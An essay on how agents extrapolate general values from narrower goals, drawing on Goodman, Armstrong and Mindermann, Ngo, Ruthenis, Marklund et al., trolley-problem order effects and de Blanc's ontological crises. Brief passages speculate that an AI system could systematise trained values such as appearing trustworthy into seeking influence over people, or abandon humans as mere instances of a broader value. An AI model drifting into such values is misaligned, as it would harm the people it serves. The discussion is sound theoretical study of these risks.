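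Imagining the unfamiliar cases may not test the right thing, although it seems more direct. An agent that fears leopards and cliffs will feel the first fear when it pictures a leopard, but picturing a delicious, poisoned drink triggers neither fear because the scene contains no leopard or cliff. If the agent still recoils from the poison, the reaction must come from some other goal or from the idea, perhaps formed only that morning, that it avoids death. In the second case, the agent would be checking the new purpose against itself. The transfer test depends on how an agent with the old goals would judge the new case, and these two goals alone may not provide any basis for judging poison.

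The philosopher Nelson Goodman described the general form of this problem in *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955). Call an object "grue" if someone examines it before a certain future date and it is green, or if nobody examines it before that date and it is blue. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue. The observations therefore fit both "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue", although the two predict different colours for emeralds first examined after that date. Similarly, an agent's whole history with leopards fits "avoid death until 2050 and avoid pain after that" as well as it fits "avoid death".

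The dated purpose looks needlessly complicated because of the vocabulary we use, as Goodman showed. Someone who grew up with the word "grue", and with "bleen" for the reverse, would have to mention the date to define "green". Goodman's solution was to prefer terms that people have already used successfully to make predictions. This rules out the purpose with a date in it, but it doesn't help anyone choose between pain, death and descendants, which are all ordinary concepts with long histories of successful use.

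Even watching an agent in every possible situation would not reveal what it wants. Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann proved this in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2018). They treat behaviour as the product of a reward function, which is what the agent wants, and a planner, which turns wants into actions, possibly imperfectly. For any behaviour and any reward function, some planner would produce that behaviour from that reward function. An agent that runs from leopards may want to live and plan well. It may also want to be eaten and plan as badly as possible, or it may want nothing and just run. Choosing the simplest explanation doesn't solve the problem, because they also proved that some of these absurd explanations are almost as simple as any explanation could be.

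This matters even if we dismiss the absurd explanations. A woman who turns down a painful operation may care more about comfort than about living longer, or she may want to live and have lost her nerve. Her refusal fits both explanations. To decide between them, she has to assume something about which of her choices were mistakes. She knows more about herself than her choices reveal, and if she regrets the refusal for years, she may reasonably conclude that she lost her nerve. But that assumes her regret is a better guide to what she wanted than her refusal was.

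### Why extreme cases divide the candidates

The candidates agree about leopards because, for most of the history of animals, the things that killed them also tended to hurt them, so pain and death were strongly correlated. They disagree about surgery because even strongly correlated measures can diverge widely at the extremes, as Gregory Lewis explains in *Why the tails come apart* (2015). Height helps in basketball, and players in the American professional league average about 6 feet 7 inches, yet thousands of taller American men don't play in it. Lewis's explanation is geometric. A scatter plot of two correlated measures forms an ellipse, and since an ellipse has no sharp corner, the point furthest to the right is below the highest point.

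Suppose that *X* and *Y* are two measures of how good an option is, such as how well it protects the agent from death (*X*) and from pain (*Y*). Suppose also that both are in standard deviations from their averages, and that they are jointly normal (each follows a bell curve, and so does any weighted sum of the two) with a correlation of ρ. An option with *X* = *x* then has an expected *Y* of ρ*x*. With ρ = 0.9, an option 1 standard deviation above average on *X* should be about 0.9 above average on *Y*, a gap of 0.1. An option 4 standard deviations above average on *X* should be about 3.6 above average on *Y*, so the gap grows to 0.4.

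The difference matters more than it seems to, because options become rare so quickly this far above average. About 1 option in 31,600 is better than 4 standard deviations above average, whereas about 1 in 6,300 is better than 3.6. Individual options also vary around the expected figure, with a standard deviation of √(1 − 0.9²) ≈ 0.44, so an option exactly 4 standard deviations above average on *X* has only about an 18% chance of being at least 4 above on *Y*. An agent that searches for the best option by one measure will usually miss the best one by the other.

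A score of 3.6 is still excellent. If this were the whole problem, an agent that mistook its purpose would lose little, and nothing in the calculation would lead it to drink poison. In *The Tails Coming Apart As Metaphor For Life*, Alexander sees this difficulty and questions whether the metaphor suits morality. People with very strong grips still have fairly strong arms, but the best possible world according to one moral theory can be an abomination according to another. Taken to extremes, utilitarianism might favour filling the universe with rats on heroin, and a religious morality spending all our time singing hymns in enormous cubes of semiprecious stone.

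Alexander prefers a comparison with the Bay Area's railway map. From Balboa Park to West Oakland, it makes no difference which line a passenger takes. After that, one line goes to Richmond and another to Warm Springs, at opposite ends of the map. A passenger who has only travelled on the shared stretch cannot tell which line they are on.

The calculation assumes that an extreme option is a more extreme version of what the agent already knows, so the old correlation of 0.9 still holds. But the operation and the poison differ in kind from leopards, since people designed the operation to save lives despite causing pain and the poison to kill painlessly. Among such options the correlation might be zero, and then an option 4 standard deviations above average on *X* would be expected to be average on *Y*. If the correlation were −0.5, the option would be expected to be 2 standard deviations below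 average on *Y*. So the disagreement in the table has more to do with new kinds of option than with extremes. Even an anaesthetic, which is routine in a modern hospital, can separate pain from injury.

The measures may sometimes disagree even in ordinary life. *Contra Scott Alexander's "The Tails Coming Apart as Metaphor for Life"* argues that positive emotion and meaning, two of the things Alexander includes in happiness, are negatively correlated across their whole range, because the most meaningful life is a constant struggle against adversity for an important goal. The essay goes too far in calling the correlation perfectly negative, since a prisoner in chronic pain may have little of either. But if the correlation is negative at all, everyday choices would force people to trade meaning against positive emotion, and they could work out which they value more without waiting for an extreme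 case.

An agent could also keep all the candidates. A commenter on Alexander's essay suggests scaling them so that they roughly agree in familiar cases, then picking the option whose lowest score is highest. Suppose death by leopard scores −10 on all three purposes in the table and an ordinary day scores 0. If the operation hurts about a third as much as the leopard would, accepting it scores −3 for pain and 0 for the other two purposes. Refusing it scores 0 for pain but −10 for both death and descendants. The lowest score is −3 for accepting and −10 for refusing, so the agent should accept. By the same method, it should refuse the poison.

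The method doesn't settle the case of the child, because dying scores −10 as a way to avoid death and letting the child die scores −10 as a way to leave descendants. Its answer about the operation depends on the scale. If the operation hurt more than death by leopard, the agent would have to refuse it and die. Still, the method has the advantage of not assuming that the agent knows its purpose when it does not.

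### Simplicity and conservatism

In *Value systematization*, Ngo compares generalising about values to generalising about facts. Physicists came to see Newton's mechanics as a special case of general relativity, and biologists much animal behaviour as examples of traits that increase fitness. People balance simplicity against fit with the data when forming beliefs, and against conservatism about their existing values when forming values.

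The comparison with physics is helpful, but it fails when a generalisation needs checking. An astronomer who is unsure whether Newton or Einstein is right about Mercury can observe its orbit, but an agent that is unsure whether it was avoiding pain or death can check only its existing goals, which fit both. Conservatism therefore rules out a purpose that would lead the agent towards leopards, but it can't distinguish between purposes that preserve all the old goals equally well, so the agent has only simplicity as a basis for choosing between them.

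Ngo considers utilitarianism the clearest human example of generalising from several goals to one. It replaces many moral intuitions with a single concern for welfare. This gives clear answers where the intuitions were vague, but it also leads to some conclusions that most people find very hard to accept. Ngo's other examples preserve more of the original goals. A person with separate worries about damage to rivers, forests and animals may come to think of themselves as an environmentalist. A child who loves winning games may grow into an adult who wants large-scale achievements.

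The clear answers help someone who needs to decide what to do, but it is less obvious that they are faithful to the original goals. Ngo points out that people's rules about lying often don't settle what counts as a lie, and that a simpler underlying value can settle it. But if the old rule really had no answer, the new answer is an addition and preserves nothing. The addition may be welcome, but the person who held the old rule might have accepted a different one just as readily.

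Another of Ngo's examples shows how a simple purpose can leave something out. According to moral foundations theory, human morality has five bases, one of which is concern about harm. Many Westerners treat the other four as ways of preventing harm, so they are much less likely than others to condemn a harmless violation, such as eating a dead person who had consented to it. In everyday life, a taboo on eating people and a concern about harm lead to the same verdicts, but in this case they lead to different ones. Someone who had always felt that eating people was wrong in itself would say that the principle of preventing harm leaves out their reason for objecting.

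Part of the appeal of a single principle may come from education. A commenter on *Value systematization* reports the psychologist Jonathan Haidt's observation that, even in the West, the habit of justifying every moral judgement in terms of harm is strongest among educated people, who were brought up to reason this way. Another commenter suggests that moral philosophers compete for status partly by devising simple theories, or that people bring to ethics a taste for simplicity that works well in science. These are hypotheses, but if any of them is right, people will often find a common purpose whether or not their goals had one. Ngo himself notes that people have only a weak urge to systematise outside morality, and rarely feel a need to find the principle behind their tastes in food.

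Simplicity also depends on the agent. Ngo argues that a value is simple if the agent can easily express it in the concepts it already uses to understand the world, which is why it would be bizarre to value doing what God wants without believing in any god. This resembles Goodman's point about "grue". An agent that knows no biology can't arrive at "leave copies of my genes", however well that fits its behaviour. An agent that has a word for death but none for injury may settle on avoiding death for that reason alone.

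Simplicity can also favour narrower values, which Ngo calls value concretisation. In a hypothetical example, an AI system that wants to acquire resources goes through further training in which money is the only resource. "Acquire money" and "acquire resources" now earn the same reward, and the AI may keep whichever is simpler to represent. Similarly, people who set out to do good in general may come to care mainly about one cause. Simplicity can't be the only consideration, because the simplest values are no values at all, as one of Ngo's commenters remarks. Ngo does not specify how to weigh simplicity against conservatism, and calls the whole account very speculative.

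Ngo developed the idea mainly to predict what advanced AI systems will do. They may first learn a mixture of values that training rewarded, such as obedience and appearing trustworthy, and then systematise these into something broader, such as benevolence towards others or gaining influence over people. Ngo thinks AI systems may well do this much less than people do, and that it would be hard to predict or detect. Behaviour alone might not reveal it, since a model that behaves well everywhere could have either one general value or a great many specific ones.

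### Stopping too early

An agent that is cautious about generalising risks treating a means as an end. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) opens with an example in which an AI assistant sees Alice choose vegetables over ice cream. If she likes vegetables, the assistant should cook them more often. If she dislikes them and eats them for her health, it should look for a healthier ice cream. Her choice is the same in both cases, so an assistant that concludes "Alice likes vegetables" may miss that she eats them only for her health.

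Marklund and colleagues use an example with three states to show that this error can be disastrous, even though one might expect an agent that values the means to at least do the things that lead to the end. The states are a common state, a means and a goal. Each step earns a reward of 0 in the common state, −1 at the means and a large number, *M*, at the goal. In the common state and at the means, the agent chooses at each step whether to move or stay. If it moves from the common state, it reaches the means with a small probability ε and otherwise remains where it is. Moving from the means always takes it to the goal, and from the goal it always returns to the common state.

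A story that is not in the paper illustrates the example. A woman is saving for a holiday, and on an ordinary day she has a 1 in 100 chance of getting the fare together (ε = 0.01). A day with the fare counts as −1, because she worries about thieves. The holiday counts as 1,000 (*M* = 1,000) but leaves her with no money. If she always spends the fare on a holiday, each cycle takes an average of 100 ordinary days, one day with the fare and one day on holiday. She gains 1,000 − 1 = 999 every 102 days, or about 9.8 a day. Her worst possible long-run average is −1 a day, which she gets if she saves the fare and never spends it.

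Suppose an agent's proxy reward for what the woman wants is slightly wrong. It gives a day with the fare *M*/20 = 50 instead of −1, but is otherwise correct. Under this proxy, taking holidays earns (50 + 1,000) / 102 ≈ 10.3 a day, while keeping the fare earns 50 a day, so the agent's best policy is to get the fare and never spend it. This is the worst possible result by the woman's own standards, even though the proxy reward for a day on holiday is still twenty times that for a day with the fare.

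The proxy could be much closer to the truth and still fail. An exact condition in the longer version of the paper by Marklund and colleagues implies that, with these numbers, holding on to the fare is the best policy whenever the proxy gives that day more than about 9.9, less than 1% of what it gives the holiday. The proxy is so fragile because the goal is hard to reach. If the woman could get the fare together in a single day (ε = 1), taking holidays would earn (50 + 1,000) / 3 = 350 a day under the original proxy, and she would keep spending the fare.

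To measure how far a proxy treats means as ends, we need to distinguish reward from value. The reward of a state is what the agent gets for being there. Its value, *V*, also includes what the agent can expect afterwards if it acts as well as possible, compared with its long-run average. Having the fare saves the woman an average of 100 days of waiting, each worth about 9.8, so it is worth about 979 more than an ordinary day. The holiday is worth about 990 more. The means and the goal are therefore almost equal in value, although their rewards are −1 and 1,000.

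Marklund and colleagues say that a proxy *r̂* conflates the true reward *r* with the value *V* if

*c r̂* + *k* = (1 − β) *r* + β *V*

for some positive number *c*, some number *k*, and some β greater than 0 and at most 1. The numbers *c* and *k* are there because multiplying all the rewards by a positive number, or adding the same amount to each, doesn't change which policy is best. The degree of conflation is β. When β is close to 0, the proxy is nearly the true reward, and when it is 1, the proxy treats value as if it were reward. In the holiday example, the proxy that gives 50 to a day with the fare has β ≈ 0.05, and anything above about 0.011 would be enough to stop the woman from ever taking a holiday.

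The first of the paper's three theorems generalises this result within the three-state example. For any minimum degree of conflation above zero, if the proxy always has at least that degree, then for a large enough *M* and a small enough ε, every policy that is optimal under the proxy earns −1 a step.

Theorem 2 explains why an agent might end up with such a proxy. A common way to learn what people want is to ask them to choose between pairs of short sequences of events, and to assume that they prefer the sequence with more reward. But people also consider what is likely to happen next. Suppose someone compares single steps from the same starting state and chooses, with some randomness, according to the value of the state where each step ends. If the comparisons link all the states, directly or through others, then with unlimited data the learned reward equals the value plus a constant. The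 method treats the woman's preference for ending up with the fare as evidence that she enjoys having it, and gives the fare almost the same reward as the holiday, which is complete conflation (β = 1).

Theorem 3 combines the two. If an agent learns its reward in this way in the three-state example, its best policy earns −1 per step for every ε between 0 and 1, provided *M* exceeds (1 + ε + ε²) / (1 − ε²). With ε = 0.01 that threshold is about 1.01, so the goal only has to be worth slightly more than the penalty for the means.

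Theorem 2 applies to any environment with a finite number of states and actions, but theorems 1 and 3 concern only the three-state example. Marklund and colleagues still expect similar failures wherever the agent can't visit the best states often but can easily return to a state that is valuable only for what it leads to. They find an example in the video game Montezuma's Revenge, in which a player has to climb a ladder on the way to a key. An agent that Ibarz and colleagues had trained on a reward learned from human choices climbed to the top rung and stayed there. A person can fail in a similar way if they avoid danger in order to live well, come to treat avoiding danger as the goal, and achieve it every day by never leaving the house.

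Rewarding a means need not cause this. Marklund and colleagues cite a method that Ng, Harada and Russell published in 1999, which adds rewards for progress without changing which policies are best. In the holiday example, the method would give the agent 50 for getting the fare together and take 50 away when it spends the fare. These changes cancel over each cycle, so taking holidays still earns 9.8 a day, while holding on to the fare brings no bonus and still earns −1. Similarly, a person might enjoy getting closer to a goal without enjoying staying close to it.

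An agent that learns from choices might instead try to estimate reward and value separately. In his lecture notes *Reward Learning*, Van Roy (2025) describes a method he developed with Marklund. It assumes that people judge a sequence by adding the rewards along the way to the value of the state it ends in, and it estimates both from their choices. In principle this could reveal that Alice dislikes vegetables but expects them to do her good. The method works only to the extent that people do choose this way, and Armstrong and Mindermann proved that assumptions of this kind cannot be inferred from choices alone.

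The theorems also depend on the assumption that somebody knows the real goal. The woman in the story wants holidays, so keeping the fare is a mistake. Mill's miser seems to want the money for itself. If so, an adviser who persuaded him to spend it all on holidays would be treating his end as a means. Because his savings would look the same as hers, the adviser would have to find out whether he still wants anything the money could buy to tell whether he has stopped too early or has acquired a new terminal value.

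## Replacing the original goals: order, changed concepts and undoing a step

In *Value Formation*, the agent drops its old goals once it has a general one, though discovering a purpose behind several goals doesn't require giving them up. After the agent adopts "avoid death", leopards and cliffs matter to it only as far as they affect its chance of dying.

### What the agent stops caring about

Replacing the original goals makes no difference while the world stays the same. In the earlier example, each leopard added 2 percentage points to the agent's chance of dying, and a goal with a strength of 2 per point matched its old fear of 4 per leopard. But if the agent moves to a country where the leopards are tame and some of the wells are poisoned, a leopard adds nothing to the risk and a well adds 3 points. The old goals would make the agent avoid leopards with a strength of 4 and drink from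 the wells, while the new goal would make it ignore the leopards and avoid the wells with a strength of 6.

The agent can't keep both the old goals and the new one at full strength, because the new goal already has the combined strength of the old ones. A wild leopard would then frighten it with a strength of 8, twice as much as before, although it had learned nothing new about leopards. It could instead halve the strength of every goal, so that a tame leopard would count for 2 and a poisoned well for 3. This compromise is untidy, but if the agent has mistaken its purpose, the mistake has half as much influence.

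Ruthenis gives two human examples of full replacement. A woman who instinctively shies away from murder decides that what she really dislikes is people dying. She sets out to minimise the number of people killed, and can now do things she couldn't before, such as killing a serial killer herself. The other example is the vain man who decided that he valued status and swapped his cars and silk pillows for yachts and champagne.

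The woman's new value mostly agrees with her old one, since she didn't want to murder her neighbours before and doesn't now. The two differ even in ordinary life, because her aversion only ruled out actions, while minimising killings may also require her to act, for example by helping the police to find a violent man in the next street if she can.

The transfer test produces a sharper conflict if the serial killer will murder three more people unless she shoots him, and nobody else can stop him. The new value favours shooting, because one person would die instead of three, but the woman with her old aversion would refuse. Her refusal suggests that she also cared about not killing anyone with her own hands, since a person who disliked only deaths would have no reason to recoil from this killing. Someone defending the change could still call the refusal a mistake, because the aversion was there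 to keep people alive. But if she replaces the aversion before she thinks about such a case, she will discount the reaction from which she could have learned that she had generalised wrongly.

What she cares about has also changed. The aversion protected everyone she met from her, including the killer, whose life she now counts as one in a total. It is hard to say whether her earlier self would endorse that. Ruthenis thinks some people have a mental veto that stops the generalising at a certain point and makes them accept less coherent decisions as a result, and suggests that this is how people become deontologists, who judge acts by rules rather than results. If she had such a veto, she would reject the new value.

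The vain man's new value agrees with his old goals in the house where he grew up, because the expensive things there were also the soft and fast ones. It fails the transfer test if silk becomes so cheap that everybody has it. He would then lose interest in his silk pillow, though as a boy he would have gone on liking how it felt. It also fails the object test, because he used to care about things he could touch and now cares about what people think of him. His change has smaller consequences than the woman's, but it may be less faithful to the original goals, since her aversion to murder plainly had something to do with death, while he may never have cared about status as a boy.

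Ruthenis says the man still loves his cars, but only as instances of something more abstract. The same attitude toward people would be alarming, because a man who loved his friends only as instances of good company would exchange them for better company. Ruthenis similarly worries that an AI system that starts out valuing humanity might decide that it valued humans as examples of some broader category, and give them up for a different example.

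### Why the order matters

What an agent ends up valuing can depend on which of its goals it used first. In Ruthenis's example, a person likes looking at spiders, likes learning about spider biology, and wants to flee when a spider is close, all with equal strength. They live in a country with few spiders, so they spend their days looking at pictures of spiders and reading about them online. They merge these two interests into "I like spiders". Then they move to a country full of spiders and discover that spiders frighten them.

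They might now revise the value to "I like spiders, but only from a distance", or they might suppress the fear because it conflicts with a value they already hold. If they had grown up among spiders, all three attitudes would have been active at the same time, and they might have concluded that spiders are quite neat but unsettling.

The rule about combined strength explains why the fear can be outweighed. If each attitude has a strength of 1, then when a spider walks across the table, the person's wish to look at it is as strong as their wish to get away. Their interest in biology plays no part, because they can read about spiders anywhere. But the early merger produces "I like spiders", which has a strength of 2 and applies to the spider on the table too, so it outweighs the fear by 2 to 1. The merger has extended the interest in biology to a situation it was never about.

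The same thing could happen to the agent avoiding leopards. Suppose it fears leopards, bees and deep snow, but lives where snow is rare. Leopards and bees both hurt, so it settles on "avoid pain" and drops those two fears. If it later becomes drowsy in the snow, "avoid pain" favours falling asleep over a painful walk to shelter, and may be strong enough to override the fear of snow. A second agent with the same three fears grows up in the mountains, where leopards and snow are the main dangers, and settles on "avoid death". (Theorists of idealised preference disagree about whether better information would bring the two agents back together.)

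Experiments on moral judgement, mostly using versions of the trolley problem, offer some evidence that order matters. In the Switch case, a runaway boxcar will kill five people unless somebody diverts it onto a sidetrack, where it will kill one. In the Push case, the only way to save the five is to push a man into its path. Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012), in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, showed pairs of cases like these in different orders to professional philosophers and two groups of non-philosophers. Of the philosophers who saw Push first, 73% rated the two acts the same on a seven-point scale, compared with 54% of those who saw Switch first. People who had just condemned the push tended to judge the switch harshly too, but accepting the switch first did not lead people to accept the push.

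The experimenters then asked about the doctrine of double effect, which holds that it is worse to kill someone as a means of saving others than as a side effect of saving them. Schwitzgebel's *The Instability of Professional Philosophers' Endorsement* (2012) reports that 62% of the philosophers who saw Switch first endorsed the doctrine, but only 46% of those who saw Push first. The gap widened to 70% against 28% when the experimenters also ordered a second pair of cases to push opinion in the same direction. Those cases concerned whether the same reckless act is worse if it happens to kill someone. Among those with a doctorate in philosophy and a specialisation or competence in ethics, the figures were 62% and 29%. Schwitzgebel interprets the results to mean that the order influenced how some philosophers judged the cases, and that they then chose a principle that fitted those judgements.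 This would be a serious problem for extrapolation, because the agent keeps the principle and discards the judgements.

Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2015), in *Philosophers’ biased judgments persist despite training, expertise and reflection*, repeated the experiment with 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects. Instead of Push, some participants saw a Drop case, in which the man falls through a trapdoor when someone pulls a lever. Half the participants had to wait 15 seconds before answering and were told to consider both sides and other versions of the case.

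The order of the cases again affected people's judgements. On a scale where 7 means extremely bad, Switch scored an average of 3.2 when it came first and 4.2 when it came second, a difference of 0.62 standard deviations. The average for Push changed much less, from 5.5 to 5.2 (0.18 standard deviations). When Switch came first, 24% of people rated the two cases equally, compared with 45% when Push came first. Order affected philosophers about as much as other participants. The effect was no smaller for participants who had to reflect, or for philosophers who claimed expertise on these cases or a stable opinion about them.

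The effect of order on philosophers' principles did not replicate. Of those who saw Switch first, 59% endorsed double effect, compared with 62% after the other order. The confidence interval for that difference excludes a gap like the one in the earlier study, but only 66 of the philosophers had taken part under conditions close to the original ones, too few for a direct comparison. The cases people saw still affected some of their principles. After Drop, 32% of philosophers said that it is morally better to do harm in a personal, face-to-face way than impersonally, compared with 22% after Push.

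Order doesn't affect every judgement equally either. In *Order effects in moral judgment*, Wiegmann, Okan and Nagel (2012) argue that it affects only judgements of acts people normally accept, and only when they have just considered an act they reject. Their experiment largely confirmed this. Accidents of order may therefore have little effect on an agent's firm convictions but much more on its milder attitudes.

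The experiments differ from the spider example because they varied the order in which people read cases over a few minutes, not the order in which someone exercises their motives over years. Even with a shift from 24% to 45%, most participants could have given the same answer in either order. Path dependence also requires an early influence that lasts, but Schwitzgebel thinks only that philosophers' opinions are unstable, not that a single session has a lasting effect on them.

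But replacement could make a passing influence last. Someone who has just read Push might conclude that killing one person to save five is always equally bad, adopt that as a principle, and afterwards dismiss the milder view of Switch that she would have taken on another day. Rehren (2020) found that reasoned changes of mind could not easily explain why people's moral judgements changed over time. If so, the judgements someone has on the day she generalises may depend a good deal on chance. The studies therefore support path dependence as a real risk for people who replace their judgements with principles, but they don't show how often it determines what people end up valuing.

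### When a concept changes or turns out to be empty

The agent can also discover that its value contains a faulty concept. Ruthenis describes two extremes. At one, the thing the agent cares about turns out to consist of smaller parts. A person who learns that human beings consist of cells can still care about human beings while being indifferent to how the bacteria in a friend's gut are arranged. At the other extreme, it doesn't exist. A believer who valued serving God and loses their faith has nothing left to serve. They may remember that they had sought a higher purpose or a sense of belonging, and look for these elsewhere. Most cases lie in between, such as when somebody stops believing in souls and transfers their concern to minds.

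Some researchers call such a discovery an ontological crisis. An agent's ontology is the set of things that its model of the world contains. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) gives the example of an agent that has to maintain a certain temperature, which it models as the motion of atoms. If the agent adopts quantum physics, in which atoms are not clearly defined objects, it no longer has a way to score the states of the world.

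De Blanc's solution is to translate each state of the new model into states of the old one and use the old scores. The translation, φ, can be uncertain, giving a probability φ(*t* | *s*) that the new state *s* corresponds to the old state *t*. If *U*₀ is the old utility function, the new one is

*U*₁(*s*) = Σ φ(*t* | *s*) *U*₀(*t*),

where the sum is over all the old states *t*. A state that corresponds to a good old state with probability 0.5 and to a worthless one with probability 0.5 gets half the score of the good one.

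To find φ, de Blanc also introduces a translation in the opposite direction, from old states to new, and looks for the pair of translations that best lets each model imitate the other. Translating a new state into the old model, predicting the effect of an action there and translating the result back should give the same prediction as the new model. The same should hold starting from the old model, and the two models should also agree about what the agent will observe in each state. De Blanc measures the mismatches with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. A program then adjusts the translations step by step to reduce the total mismatch.

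In de Blanc's example, an agent believes it is in a corridor with four places. It can move left or right, and can see only whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. It wants to be at the right end. It then discovers that the corridor has five places. The table gives the best translation from ten runs of the program and the scores that follow from it. The last column adds a goal that is not in de Blanc's paper.

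| New place | Matching old place | Score if the goal was the right end | Score if the goal was the third place |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 (probability 0.503) or 3 (0.496) | 0 | 0.496 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| 5 | 4 | 1 | 0 |

The agent should still go to the right end. The translation is less accurate in the middle. When the agent moves right from the third of the five places, it reaches the fourth. Translating into the old model, moving right there and translating back gives the fourth place a probability of only about 0.36, and wrongly gives the right end about 0.50. This error does no harm if the agent only wants to be at the right end.

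Under this method, an agent that wanted the third of the four places should now aim for the fourth of the five, with the middle place worth about half as much. But the agent might have wanted to be two steps from the left end, or one step from the right. These were the same place in the old corridor, but in the new one they are the third and fourth places. The method selects the fourth only because of how the two corridors match, and even a better match between models couldn't settle what the agent cared about. De Blanc briefly considers a similar doubt about the original goal, asking whether the agent should stand one step short of the right end now that the corridor is longer.

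De Blanc calls the method ad hoc. It works only for models with a finite number of states, takes too much computation for large models, and assumes that the agent's senses and possible actions stay the same. *What's a good ontology?* (2015) describes the method as a preliminary attempt and raises the more general question of which changes to a model should not change its answers.

"Avoid death" can run into this trouble even without quantum physics. Suppose the agent's old model has two states, alive, which scores 0, and dead, which scores −10. It then learns that surgeons can stop a patient's heart for an hour and start it again. This new state resembles the old dead state in what the patient experiences, but it is more like being alive in what can happen next, because the patient can wake up. If a translation gave each old state a probability of 0.5, the hour would score −5, and the agent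 might refuse an operation that would add years to its life. The −5 comes from a resemblance between two models, and nothing the agent feared about wolves or cliffs supports it.

A person on a ventilator who will never regain consciousness is a harder case, because more information about the body might not settle whether the agent should count this as dying. Its original goals offer little help, since fears of wolves and cliffs don't apply to ventilators. While the agent simply ran from wolves, it never had to decide exactly what counts as dying. Once it has replaced its original goals, its entire reason for avoiding wolves depends on that concept.

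### Translating a value or changing it

It isn't obvious that an agent's values have to change when it starts to think in more general terms. Ngo and Ruthenis disagreed about this in an online exchange. Ngo argued that finding a higher-level concept often changes the lower-level ones. Before Darwin, people had a vague idea, mixed with theology, that animals were well fitted to their surroundings. Darwin's theory showed that this idea had never been quite clear, rather than leaving it intact and adding a new one above it.

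Ruthenis replied that Ngo was conflating discovering that a concept is faulty, which may well change a value, with relating a sound concept to a larger picture, which need not. For example, someone who loves Alice and Bob may learn economics and work to improve the whole economy, but only for Alice and Bob's sake. Ngo objected that joining a political group does change how people feel about friends who disagree with it. Ruthenis conceded that people are messy and turned to an example about gears.

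Suppose someone wants a particular gear in a large machine to turn once a minute, and then learns what the machine does and what the gear contributes to it. Ruthenis saw no reason for their wish to change, because their beliefs about the gear itself were correct all along. Ngo offered several reasons why it might. As the gear wears down, they may have to decide what counts as the same gear. If they learn about relativity, they will find that "once a minute" depends on the observer. Or they may realise that they had cared about whichever gear drives the piston, and that a different gear does so.

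Ruthenis answered that the wear and the relativity were changes in the person's model of the gear, which the example was meant to exclude, and that the mix-up over the piston was an ordinary factual mistake. If I mean to send money to a friend and find I have the wrong account number, I correct the number and still want the same thing. Ngo then changed the case so that nobody is mistaken. The person used to care about this physical gear, which does drive the piston, but now cares about whichever gear drives the piston and wouldn't mind a copy taking its place. The new concern might also be easier to define if the gear repairs itself by constantly replacing its atoms. Ruthenis replied that the person was learning about their value rather than changing it, because they had never considered a copy and found out what they already cared about when asked.

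In the gear example, the transfer test can distinguish learning about oneself from a change in values, at least in principle. If the person would have accepted a copy when they first became attached to the gear, they have learned something about themselves. If they would have refused, their value has changed. They may also have had no answer, in which case they have made a decision and learned nothing. Asking them afterwards is unreliable because people readily justify answers they never gave.

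Ruthenis seems right about the case with perfect knowledge, and Ngo accepted much of the argument. But that case rarely applies to human values, because concepts such as death or harm have unclear boundaries and people care about several things that conflict. The exchange also bears on the replacement rule, because if work on the economy can remain a means of helping Alice and Bob, an agent can gain a general concept and keep the original goal as its end. Ngo asked why people's general goals so often stop being means. Ruthenis answered that people never stop acquiring values, so a goal they pursue long enough becomes a value. Ngo thought it more important that general values give clearer answers. On Ruthenis's account, replacement may happen to people over time, and the agent in the running example need not infer that it has a reason to stop caring about wolves.

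### Going back

The main remedy is to keep the original goals, so that the agent can undo a step and try again. *Value Formation* calls this decompiling. Suppose a smoker's concern for their health keeps overriding their wish to smoke. They might work out that this wish combined two older ones, to relax under stress and to feel cool, and satisfy both with a stylish fidget toy. The former believer who looks for belonging outside the church does much the same. Ruthenis also thinks people can use decompiling to counter the worst effects of the order in which goals were combined. The spider enthusiast who has suppressed their fear could take "I like spiders" apart, look at all three attitudes together, and recombine them.

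In the enthusiast's case this seems likely to work, because a spider on the table will remind them of the fear whether or not they approve of it. It works less well if the old goals have faded. Ruthenis suggests that in people, rewards that would have kept the old values going can reinforce a new one instead. When the vain man buys champagne, he enjoys the admiration, which strengthens his interest in status. His pleasure in the feel of silk isn't reinforced in this way and may disappear. If he later looks for what he liked before he cared about status, he will find nothing to compare with his current value, or will reconstruct his childhood from it.

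Ruthenis contrasts people with an AI system whose learning has stopped. The system's original tendencies would stay unchanged, so it could undo a bad generalisation and redo it as often as necessary. Ruthenis tentatively suggests that its final value might then not depend on the order at all.

Keeping the old goals doesn't help if the agent refuses to consult them. The woman who now minimises killings may see that, if she recovered her aversion to murder, she would refuse to shoot the next serial killer, and two more people would die as a result. Going back is a mistake by her new value, so she could remember the aversion and still treat it as a temptation. Some of the vetoes Ruthenis describes prevent the agent from even considering an alternative, as when a believer in spirits refuses to consider any account of the world without them.

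Undoing a step also doesn't help if the agent never took it. Ruthenis notes that people often adopt a ready-made answer from an ideology or a religion instead of working one out from their own goals. Someone who adopted "promote human prosperity" from a teacher didn't derive it from earlier goals, so there are none to recover. To compare it with their fears of wolves and cliffs, they would have to start the extrapolation from scratch.

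An agent that expects these problems could prepare for them. Before replacing her aversion, the woman could write down what she thinks about killing the serial killer and why, and agree with a friend to revisit the question a year later. The note would preserve her verdict but not the revulsion behind it, and she could still tear it up. Keeping the old goals at half strength would protect more, because they would still influence what she does and so would be less likely to fade.

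She could also avoid committing to one reading. Stuart Armstrong's concept extrapolation, developed for AI, is about how to extend a concept to cases unlike those an agent learned it from. In AXRP's *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong* (2022), he says that some cases have a single obvious answer (a car in a slightly different colour is still a car), but that after an extreme change of ontology it may be really unclear what to do. In unclear cases, the idea is to keep several readings. The agent with "avoid death" could keep "avoid having my heart stop", "avoid the permanent failure of my brain" and "avoid never being conscious again". Under all three, it should run from a wolf. The readings have different implications on the ventilator, and the agent would know that its fear of wolves had not already settled which one to follow. It would still have to choose if it had to leave instructions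 for its doctors.

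## Widening concern from one's own survival to the prosperity of all

However the agent reads "avoid death", the death is its own. It gets from there to human prosperity by deciding that the point of not dying is for people to live well. The agent may well have wanted to stay alive so that it could live well itself, but its answer is about people in general, and its history with wolves and cliffs involved nobody else.

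### Two changes in one step

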